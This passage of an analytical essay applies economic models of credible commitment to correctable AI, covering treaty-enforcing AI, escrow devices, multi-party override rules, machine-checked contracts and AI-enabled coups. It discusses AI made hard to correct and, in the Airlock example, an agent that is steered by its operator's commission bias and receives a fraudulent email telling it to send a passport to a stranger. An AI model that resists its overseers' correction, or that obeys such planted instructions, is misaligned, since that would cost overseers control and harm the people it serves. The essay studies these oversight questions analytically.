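Bilbiie also looked at a government that dislikes changing the contract from one period to the next. Even if it starts with the ideal fine, it will cut the fine each period. If each period's fine is two-thirds of the last, a fine of 100 falls to about 13 after five periods. In this model, the government's dislike of changing the contract postpones the problem but doesn't solve it. As real examples of institutions that failed to hold, he mentions New Zealand's inflation contract, which was changed more than once, and McCallum's example of the American gold standard, which lapsed in practice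 without being formally abolished.

Economists who defend delegation object to what these models leave out. Rotondi (2000), replying to Jensen with the same model, gives the central banker a reputation of his own. The banker announces a target of zero inflation and intends to hit it whatever the government does with the fine. If the government then cuts the fine, it incurs the reappointment cost and still gets no surprise inflation, so it leaves the fine alone. The cost has to be high enough, but it no longer has to be infinite. Driffill and Rotondi (2003), in *Delegation of monetary policy*, conclude that delegation does more than relocate the problem, because it lets some governments that care little about the future sustain zero inflation when they couldn't do so alone.

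### Procedures that make it hard to go back

According to Rotondi, Persson and Tabellini replied to McCallum that the institution has to be hard to change only for as long as existing wage agreements last. A government that needs two years to change its central bank's terms can't surprise people whose wages are fixed for one year, because they will have negotiated new wages by the time the change takes effect. The supplier in the parts order is in a similar position. It is exposed only from the day it spends 40 until the day the factory pays, so it needs to be able to trust the factory only for that period.

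Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, make a related objection to McCallum. Political institutions can make renegotiating the terms of delegation slow, unrewarding or even impossible. In their example, governments that wanted to take away the European Central Bank's independence would have to amend the European Union's treaties, and every member state would have to ratify the amendment. McCallum's consolidated government has no such procedure, because it decides alone and immediately.

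It is easier to protect an institution that will make many decisions than to protect each decision separately. A government would struggle to protect an inflation promise directly by treaty, because treaties are slow to write as well as to change, and nobody can put next year's interest rates in one.

A procedure also helps by requiring several people to agree. In *The limits of delegation*, Keefer and Stasavage (2003) study *veto players*, the people or bodies who must consent to a change of policy. They find that veto players can make a government's promises more credible, depending on who controls the agenda, how uncertain people are about what happens if the veto players don't agree, and whether the veto players have delegated the decision to an independent agency. The veto players also have to want different things. Suppose an override needs the consent of three people, and each favours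 it 60 per cent of the time. If their views are independent, all three consent only about 22 per cent of the time. If they always think alike, all three consent 60 per cent of the time, and two of the vetoes add nothing. A factory gains little by requiring two managers to sign an override if both receive a bonus for cutting costs.

An override can also be allowed but carry a deliberate penalty. In a model that Susanne Lohmann published in 1992, the government can overrule its central banker but takes a fixed loss when it does, so overruling is worthwhile only in a serious crisis. The banker knows this and, in such a crisis, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. This is close to a safety exception with a penalty for using it, and it keeps some flexibility that Rogoff's strict banker would lose.

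Moving a temptation may help if people can see it in its new place. Several economists have argued that the public may be unable to check what a policymaker does from day to day but can read the law that sets up the central bank. Jensen replied that this benefit comes from assuming the law is transparent, not from delegation itself. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff added that the government could secretly compensate the banker for a fine imposed under the contract. A published contract is therefore convincing only if outsiders can rule out a private deal behind it.

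### A delegate who knows more than the law

According to all these replies, overriding a central bank is harder than breaking a promise directly. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, grants McCallum the opposite assumption, that a government can bind itself to an institution only by the same means and with the same difficulty as it can bind itself to a policy. He finds that delegation can still be worthwhile.

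In Perino's model, a government wants a firm to complete a project, such as a new technology or a large construction job, and promises a reward *T* on completion. The firm chooses how much effort *x* to make, and more effort makes success more likely. Once the project is finished, the government would rather pay nothing, and might claim that the work wasn't successful.

To make its promise believable, the government can write it into law. This costs *c*, which is higher for a constitutional amendment than for an administrative rule. Changing the law afterwards costs *c* again. If *λ* is the cost to the public of each unit of reward, the government keeps its promise only if

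*λT* ≤ *c*.

It has no reason to spend more on codifying the promise than this requires, so it sets *c* equal to *λT*. Every increase in the reward then raises its legal costs, which it bears whether or not it pays the firm, and also raises the payment if it makes one.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let *λ* be 1 and let the chance of success be √*x*. The calculation has three steps:

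1. The firm's expected profit is √*x* · *T* − *x*. This is highest when √*x* = *T*/2, so the firm's effort is *T*²/4 and its chance of success is *T*/2.
2. If the project is worth *B* to the public, the government's payoff is (*T*/2)(*B* − *T*) − *T*²/4, because Perino counts the firm's effort as a cost to society. The best reward is *B*/3. For a project worth 3, that is 1, and the payoff is 3/4.
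3. A credible promise also costs *c* = *T*. Subtracting this lowers the best reward to (*B* − 2)/3, which is 1/3 for a project worth 3. The chance of success falls from 1/2 to 1/6 and the government's payoff falls to 1/12.

Now suppose the government lets an official set the reward after the firm has finished. The official understands that firms work only if they expect payment, so he would like to pay 1. But the government would override anything above 1/3, because changing the law costs it only 1/3. The official pays 1/3, the firm expects this, and the payoff is still 1/12. When everyone knows the project's value, delegation achieves nothing and McCallum is right.

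The result changes if the project's value is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 6 or nothing. The firm learns the value before it starts, but the government learns it only at the end. No law can make the reward depend on the value, so the reward must be the same in both cases. The average value is still 3, so the best credible reward is still 1/3, and half the time the government pays it for a worthless project.

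An official who can tell the two cases apart pays nothing for a worthless project, so the firm doesn't start one. For a valuable project, he pays as much as he can without the government overriding him. The government's payoff is now half of (3*T* − 3*T*²/4), minus the certain cost *T* of the law. The payoff is highest at *T* = 2/3.

| | Fixed reward | Official decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spent on making the promise credible | 1/3 | 2/3 |
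| Reward for a valuable project | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward for a worthless project | 1/3 | 0 |
| Chance that a valuable project succeeds | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Government's average payoff | 1/12 | 1/6 |

The government's payoff doubles, although binding itself is no easier than before. A stronger commitment is now worthwhile because the official won't waste it on bad projects. Perino proves the general version for a value that follows a bell curve. The government prefers to delegate, and chooses a stronger commitment, whenever the official responds at all to what he learns. If hiring a good official is expensive, the government may decide not to delegate, but if it does, it still chooses the stronger commitment.

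Unlike the government, the official in this model isn't tempted to withhold payment after the work is done, and the government can change his decision only by paying *c*.

### Why a correctable AI adds no binding force

None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying their models to it is an inference. The models' implications for AI depend mainly on how easily a principal can change its delegate's decision.

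A principal that appoints a fully correctable AI to keep its promises is as free to break them as before, because it only has to tell the AI to decide differently. A government that dislikes its central bank's decision, by contrast, has to change a law, wait for an official's term to end or start a public fight. In Perino's terms, the principal loses nothing by overriding the AI, so no reward that depends on the AI alone is credible.

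The AI can't supply the other benefits of a central bank either. In Rotondi's account, the central banker protects his reputation by resisting the government, but a correctable AI must not resist its principal. In McCallum's, the bank is useful because it is more patient than the politicians. An AI of the kind Christiano describes acts on its overseer's present preferences, so it will be as impatient as its overseer.

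Giving a state's AI the legal protection a central bank has would make the state's commitments more binding, but only by making the AI harder to correct. Insulating central bankers is reasonably safe partly because people understand them fairly well and can eventually replace them. Nobody yet understands advanced AI systems that well. A commitment therefore has to bind through what the principal itself would lose by overriding the AI.

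The parts order also shows how the word "relocation" can mislead. The factory's managers could always cancel the order, so they were the ones who might be tempted to cancel, even when the agent made the promise. If the managers make the promise themselves, the supplier can see whose incentives it should examine.

### Using the AI's judgement without relying on its independence

An AI might still do the other half of the official's job, telling good projects from bad ones. Suppose the government in Perino's example promises by law to pay whatever its AI decides, up to 2/3. The AI examines the finished work and reports whether it is valuable.

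The law alone isn't enough, because the government can avoid paying without repealing it. It can retrain or instruct the AI to call every project worthless. If changing the AI's answer costs the government *k*, the largest credible reward is the smaller of *c* and *k*. For a fully correctable AI, *k* is close to zero, so the firm does no work. The government would have done better with a fixed reward of 1/3, which doesn't depend on anybody's judgement.

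The promise therefore has to cover interference with the AI. Building contracts have long dealt with a similar problem. The owner often hires an architect to certify that the work is good enough, and the builder can't claim payment without the certificate. In *Hickman v Roberts* (1913), an architect had held back certificates on the owner's instructions. The House of Lords let the builders recover their money anyway, so the owner couldn't use his influence over the architect to avoid paying.

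A contract could treat an AI the same way. The principal may stop, retrain or instruct the AI at any time, but if it does so before the AI has judged the work, an outside expert judges it instead. The AI stays fully correctable and the firm still gets a fair decision. If the expert is slower or less accurate than the AI, both sides lose something when the principal steps in, but a principal that has found a real fault can fix it and still pay what it owes.

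Interference is harder to notice with an AI than with an architect. The owner in *Hickman* had to persuade a professional who could later testify against him. A line in an AI's instructions might have the same effect, much like the secret payment to a central banker that worried Obstfeld and Rogoff. The firm would need a reliable record of which version of the AI judged its work and under what instructions, or the right to have the expert check some of the AI's decisions.

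The AI also has to be fairly accurate. Perino's official may respond too weakly to what he learns, but he never gets the direction wrong. Suppose an AI sometimes mistakes a valuable project for a worthless one, and equally often does the reverse, and the firm can't predict when. If the AI is wrong about one project in twenty, the government's payoff is about 0.13, still well above the 0.083 it gets from a fixed reward. If the AI is wrong about one in eight, the advantage is gone. A government with a less accurate AI should promise a fixed reward and not use the AI.

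The AI's judgement matters less in routine trade. When the factory orders standard parts at 60, it knows what they are worth to it, so a fixed price is enough. Judgement matters most in agreements whose terms nobody can write down completely, such as research contracts or a shared response to accidents. In those cases, an AI could make it worthwhile for principals to accept larger override costs than they would for a fixed rule.

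### When moving the promise is a gain

McCallum's objection is strongest when the same party makes both promises. A government that promises to leave its central bank alone has the same courts, legislature and reputation as one that promises low inflation. Perino deliberately assumes this in his model, and summarises Jensen as finding that delegation has no effect unless the principal loses more by overriding the delegate than by breaking the promise directly.

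Moving a promise from an AI to its principal moves it to somebody who can lose something by breaking it. The AI has no assets to seize, and its record is a poor guide to its conduct because somebody may have retrained it since. A principal such as a factory has a bank account, a legal identity and perhaps twenty years of paid invoices.

In the parts order, the managers keep the deal only if their override cost exceeds 50. A 70 per cent chance of a successful lawsuit costs them 35, and a one-in-ten chance that suppliers hear of the breach costs them 27 in trade. Neither is enough alone, but together they come to 62, so the managers keep the deal. If the same promise came from the agent and nobody could hold the factory to it, the override cost would be zero.

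Some principals are hardly better at making credible commitments than their AI. Suppose the factory's owners set up a separate company with 5 in the bank and let it run the purchasing agent. A court can award the supplier 50, but the supplier will collect only 5, and the company has no reputation to protect. The supplier could ask the owners to guarantee the payment or to get a guarantee from a bank. The bank may also be tempted to refuse payment, but it would save only 60 and could lose its whole guarantee business. Moving the commitment to another party helps if that party has more to lose, relative to what it would gain by cheating, than the previous one. A state often has the most to lose, but it also controls the courts that would make it pay.

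## Who enforces the promise against the most powerful party?

A supplier can sue a factory because a state enforces the court's rulings. When two states sign a treaty, no higher authority can enforce it in the same way. Christiano has often pictured filling this gap with a *treaty AI*, a system that enforces an agreement between two parties. Neither party may correct the AI, since either could then switch it off to escape enforcement. He finds the idea a bit scary because the parties could not stop the AI if it went wrong.

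Christiano's remedy is to let a judiciary correct the AI. The judges can be too slow or expensive to enforce the treaty themselves. Suppose two states deposit money with an AI that monitors a ceasefire and fines whoever breaks it. The AI might rule on thousands of incidents a day, while the judges examine a dozen disputed rulings a month and order a repair if they find a fault. But Christiano admits that somebody has to set up the judiciary, which raises the same questions. A state that can appoint, bribe or frighten the judges can have them order changes to the AI in that state's favour.

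### Every guard needs a guard

Each enforcer needs somebody who can correct its errors, and whoever can correct it can undo the promise. Adding another level doesn't help if the new level is easier to corrupt. Suppose one state would gain 50 by escaping the treaty. Tampering with the AI would cost the state 200 and bribing the judges would cost 80, but winning over the committee that appoints the judges would cost only 20. The override cost is then 20, which is less than the state would gain, and making the AI more secure wouldn't raise it.

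The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another, a society needs infinitely many guards, which is impossible.

Hurwicz distinguishes a legal game, in which people choose only among the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which also includes illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. He therefore rejects the claim that a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only his own behaviour, enforces itself, because the claim usually rests on legal moves alone. For example, two states may both do best to accept the AI's fines if their only other choice is to appeal, but one of them can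 also send soldiers to the data centre.

Physical devices can enforce some rules without a guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks where devices slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He calls such means perhaps the least important kind of enforcement, but they are the obvious place to look for an end to the chain of guards who must themselves be guarded.

### Escrow and very short commitments

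One reply to Dai about "April 15, 2040" proposed a "dumb incorrigible box" that holds resources and releases them under fixed conditions. Suppose the factory locks 60 in a box that pays the supplier when a sensor registers a pallet of the right weight, and otherwise returns the money after 30 days. The managers can still stop or retrain their purchasing agent at any time. But because nobody can correct the box, if the supplier delivers a pallet of bricks of the right weight, the factory has to get its money back afterwards, by asking for it or going to court. The factory can tolerate this because it can lose at most 60.

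Simple devices are easy to understand, but *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that a clever party can still set up their surroundings. The factory could keep its gate locked for 30 days so that no pallet reaches the sensor. Designers also have to foresee what might set the device off by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A fully automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgement. The essay predicts that simple devices will suit destructive threats better than complicated trade, so the box may strengthen the commitments that people have most reason to fear.

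The same reply to Dai suggested that an AI could resist correction only for the moment it takes to complete an *atomic* action, one that happens completely or not at all. For example, the managers could stop the agent just before or just after a purchase, but not when the money has gone and the order hasn't arrived.

This works well when both sides deliver at once. The parts take weeks to make, so the factory would have to divide the deal. It could pay in ten instalments of 6, each just before the supplier spends 4 on the next tenth of the work. The supplier never has its own money at risk, and the managers can stop the agent between payments. But the risk moves to the factory, because after nine instalments it has paid 54 for parts it can't use, and the supplier can demand much more than 6 to finish them.

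Many short commitments can also add up to a large one. An agent that makes 20 irrevocable purchases a minute, at 60 each, spends 1,200 before a manager who needs a minute to react can stop it. A spending limit that the agent can't change therefore matters as much as the length of each commitment. Neither spending limits nor short commitments can replace a ten-year treaty, because somebody has to interpret the treaty's terms as circumstances change.

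### Who may stop a shared AI?

Another reader proposed keeping the AI correctable but requiring every human party to consent to an override. Correctability exists mainly to prevent catastrophes, which every party should want to stop. But the override would work only if they all recognised the fault and agreed in time.

Suppose each party does so with probability 0.9. Suppose also that in any given year each party has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to stop a sound AI to escape its obligations. If the parties decide independently, the choice of rule has these effects:

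| Who must agree to stop the AI | Chance of stopping a faulty AI: three parties | Five parties | Chance of stopping a sound AI in a year: three parties | Five parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 73% | 59% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 97% | 99% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Any one of them | 99.9% | 99.999% | 27% | 41% |

Requiring everyone's consent protects the promise almost perfectly but makes correction unreliable, and only as fast as the slowest party. The true figures are probably worse than 73 and 59 per cent, because the parties' interests differ. If a fault in the ceasefire AI makes it overlook one state's violations, that state has a reason to withhold its consent to the correction.

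A different rule would let any party stop the AI without waiting for the others, but require all parties to agree before it is retrained or given new instructions. This protects promises not to do something. If two firms have given their product plans to a shared AI and agreed that it will never use them for one side's benefit, either firm can shut it down, but neither can change it to favor itself without the other's consent.

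The rule fails to protect any promise that the AI must act to keep. One power company could switch off the system that protects its neighbour from a blackout, and a state could stop the ceasefire AI an hour before the AI was due to impose a fine. In the example, one of five parties would do something like this in 41 per cent of years. The parties can partly repair the rule by deciding in advance what happens after a stop. If the deposits then pass to human judges, a state can't escape a fine by stopping the AI. This wouldn't prevent the blackout, because no judge can disconnect customers within a fifth of a second.

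A majority rule seems to combine the advantages of both, but it depends heavily on the parties voting independently. If two of three states always vote together, the chance that a majority stops a sound AI in a given year rises from 2.8 to 10 per cent, and the third state has no say. If there are only two parties and they disagree, they need a third to cast the deciding vote, which means returning to Christiano's judiciary.

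*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers having AI systems jointly build a far more capable one to judge whether each of them intends to keep its commitments. If they all watch the construction, no single party can easily bias it in secret. However, the arbitrator would have to keep growing as the systems it judged improved, and running it might take more resources than the extra trust was worth. It might also need to be enormously more capable than those systems. The essay points out that people still can't explain most of what a roundworm with 302 nerve cells does. The arbitrator would be useful because it understood the parties much better than they understood it, but this would also make it difficult to correct, because they would struggle to tell whether a verdict they disliked was actually mistaken.

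### Contracts that a machine checks

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to make an agent keep an agreement without anybody having to trust the agent. The method relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. It works as follows:

1. The parties write a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal, and the conditions under which the contract ends without success.
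2. The agent runs inside the *Airlock*, a program that isolates it. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools that the contract lists, such as one for making payments.
3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the clauses.
4. The Airlock checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent gets an error message.
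5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays it. If the contract ends some other way, the Airlock refunds the client.

In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The parties agree in advance on the AI model and prompt that will produce the ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating, so there is no proof that it meets the rules. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then requests another and gets the same recorded 5. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and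 the Airlock rejects that too. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the agency's bias or the email fraud, because neither action has a valid proof.

What the agent must prove can be stated exactly. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the clauses, and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the proposed action might lead from *s* to *s*′ at any point while it runs. The agent sees only part of the state, so its proof must cover every permitted state *s* that would look the same to it. For each of these, it must show two things:

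- There is at least one *s*′ for which *D*(*s*, *s*′) holds.
- Every *s*′ for which *D*(*s*, *s*′) holds also satisfies *C*(*s*′).

Without the requirement that some outcome exists, an action not covered by the contract's description of a tool would meet the condition that all its described outcomes are acceptable, because it would have none. With €900 already committed, the agent can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 stays within the budget, but it can't prove this for one capped at €1,200. The full version also covers changes in the world while the Airlock checks the proof.

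Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses then hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. The contract starts in a permitted state, and every step keeps it in one. If there is a deadline, the Airlock begins either payment or termination by then. The client can't veto a payment that the agent has earned, so a factory's managers couldn't use their override power to withhold the 60.

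These guarantees hold whatever the agent intends, provided that the proof checker is sound, the agent has no other way to act, and each tool's description covers everything that could happen when the tool is used. The clauses must also express what the parties want. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring matching dates. The work covers one agent under one contract, and nobody has yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to be useful.

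The design fits correctability better than a treaty AI does. Since the proofs don't depend on how the agent thinks, its developer could presumably stop, retrain or replace it without breaking a clause, and the client would get a refund at the deadline. No single party can correct the program that checks the proofs, but people can inspect it far more thoroughly than they can inspect an advanced AI. An error in the contract itself is harder to fix, because the Airlock ends a contract only on terms fixed at signing. The parties could probably include a term that lets an inspector end the contract, but the Airlock would act on the inspector's order only after the action in progress had finished.

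They would also have to ask who controls the machine. A third party can run the Airlock, and both sides can check its software by *remote attestation*, in which the processor signs a statement of what it is running. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may therefore host it. Attestation can reveal that the host has changed the program, but it can't stop the host from cutting the power. The processor's maker also has to be honest about the signatures, and a bank has to carry out the payment. A government can give orders to the host, the maker and the bank. This hardly matters for the family and the travel agency, because a court can deal with a dishonest host. But a state bound by an Airlock on its own territory could seize the building.

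### Promises that hold because people expect them to

Many political theorists answer that there is no final enforcer. A powerful person keeps a promise because he expects others to turn against him if he breaks it, and they would turn against him because each expects the others to.

Hurwicz gives several examples of finite chains. Voters can dismiss an elected official who tolerates corrupt inspectors, so the voters guard the official while the inspectors guard the voters. Ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their careers. He also thinks some people, whom he calls "intervenors", enforce rules because they believe in them. Three guards can also be enough if they form a circle and being watched keeps each of them honest. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

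Christiano's arrangement could form a circle too. The AI restrains the two states, the judges correct the AI, and the states can dismiss the judges if both agree. This works unless both states want the same wrong verdict. If both want to end the treaty, they can do so without cheating each other, though outsiders who relied on it may suffer.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats restraining rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a king wants to take 10 from the merchants. He loses his throne if the merchants and landowners both resist, but wins if only one group does. Each group that resists loses 2. The king offers the landowners 5 not to resist, which would leave them 7 better off today than resisting. But a king who gets away with this may take 10 from them next year, a loss worth 9 to them now. The landowners therefore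 have a reason to resist if they think this is at least 78 per cent likely and expect the merchants to resist too.

A written limit on the king's power can help both groups know when to act. Everyone can see whether he has raised a tax without Parliament's consent, but people may disagree about whether a tax is fair. Weingast stresses that differences between groups make it hard for them to agree on when to act without something to coordinate them. In his account, a constitution lasts only if the officials it limits find it in their own interest to obey it.

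In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) shows that even a dictator needs something like a constitution. To win power, he needs captains who will fight in return for later pay. Once he has won, he would rather keep the money, and no court can make him pay. His captains can refuse to fight for him again, but how much that worries him depends on whether they talk to one another.

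In an example using Myerson's formulas, a ruler collects 90 a year, and a rival attacks about once every five years. Both sides have nine captains, a larger army's advantage is somewhat more than proportional to its size, and people discount future income at 10 per cent a year. If each battle costs a captain 5, he will fight for pay of 3 a year.

| What the ruler does | Value of his future income |
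| --- | --- |
| Pays all nine captains | 315 |
| Cheats one captain, and the others don't hear of it | 316 |
| Cheats one captain, and all nine desert him | 300 |

Cheating one captain lowers the ruler's chance of winning the next battle from 50 to about 46 per cent, but it saves him 3 a year and leaves him slightly better off. The captains can foresee this, so he can't credibly recruit nine of them. If he gathers them in a court where each learns how he treats the others, he does better by paying them all. A leader can therefore become stronger by creating a body that could bring him down. The court does not protect the ruler's other subjects, however.

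Officials below the ruler also need a reason to behave. Myerson (2009) argues in *Fundamental theory of institutions* that only the promise of large future rewards deters high officials from abusing their power, and that the leader must be committed to paying them. Suppose a judge on Christiano's court could take a bribe of 20 with a 40 per cent chance of discovery. To be deterred, she must stand to lose at least 50 if caught. Her salary and pension must therefore be worth at least 50 more than her next best job, and she must believe that the states will still be paying them in ten years.

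### England after 1688

The best-known historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied it in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Earlier Stuart kings had forced people to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to bankers who had lent to the Crown. After the revolution, Parliament controlled taxation and could examine how the king spent the money. The Act of Settlement of 1701 barred monarchs from dismissing judges at will, starting in 1714. Monarchs also had reason to believe they could be removed, because the English had removed two kings in forty years.

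North and Weingast argued that lenders responded to this change. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Despite the extra borrowing, the government's interest rate fell from 14 per cent on long-term loans in 1693 to 8 per cent on a large loan the next year and about 3 per cent in the 1730s.

Later historians questioned how much of this the constitution explains. In 1996, Gregory Clark found no sign of the revolution in the returns on private assets such as land, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it made property in general much safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh reported in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades, rose during wars and moved with Dutch rates. David Stasavage pointed out that a veto can stop a king from cancelling his debts but can't make Parliament raise the taxes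 to pay them. He thought it mattered which party held power, because many of the government's creditors supported the Whigs.

These findings weaken the claim that new rules quickly made the state trustworthy. They fit the idea that shared expectations strengthen a promise, since lenders may need decades to learn what to expect. Two states that wanted to rely on an AI treaty next year could not wait that long.

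Writing down an enforcement procedure doesn't create those expectations. In 1215, Magna Carta allowed 25 barons to seize King John's castles if he broke its terms. The pope annulled it at John's request within about ten weeks, and civil war followed. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* sets out three conditions for a constitution to enforce itself. The constitution must publicly set clear limits on the ruler, benefit both him and the citizens who agree to it, and serve all the politically important groups. An AI treaty that left out a major military power would fail the third condition.

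Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticise the common habit of equating law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. Their criticism matters for treaties, because states have no such government above them. But a treaty still needs participants who can withhold something the strongest party wants.

### What happens if AI replaces the officials?

A ruler may depend on his officials more than on the general public. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* observes that constitutional rules often have no effect, and suggests that rulers are restrained mainly by the administrators who must carry out their policies. A king who wants an illegal tax needs people to collect it. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so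 the power to challenge him.

These theories concern human officials, but they suggest what could happen if a government replaced those officials with AI. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials to cooperate, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is less than 1 per cent. If AI does their work and the order needs only five engineers, the chance that all five obey is 77 per cent. Real officials watch one another, so one refusal may encourage more, or frightened officials may all obey, but a ruler who needs fewer people still has fewer possible refusals to worry about.

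People who seize power have always needed others to fight and govern for them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this need. In Myerson's example, the ruler pays his nine captains because they could desert him. Fully correctable AI soldiers would not desert whoever controlled them, so a ruler who controlled them would not need to pay captains or fear the court.

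O'Keefe's law-following agents would refuse unlawful orders, but a ruler who can retrain them can remove the refusal from every copy at once. The restraint would then have to come from the people who control the training. A country could require the developer, a court and an independent inspectorate to all approve any retraining of official AI systems, while letting any one of them stop the systems.

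That rule would make it harder to turn the AI against the public. It would also let one of the three shut down the police or the tax office, so the country would need enough trained people to keep essential services running by hand. Those people would be useful even if nobody used the shutdown, because their refusal to cooperate would still matter to a ruler.

A ruler who used AI to replace people's cooperation would still face some restraints. He might need foreign chips, or taxes from citizens who could stop working. But each thing that AI lets him do without others' cooperation leaves them with less to withhold. It also makes his promises less believable, since a lender or a foreign government can no longer count on anyone at home to make him keep his word.
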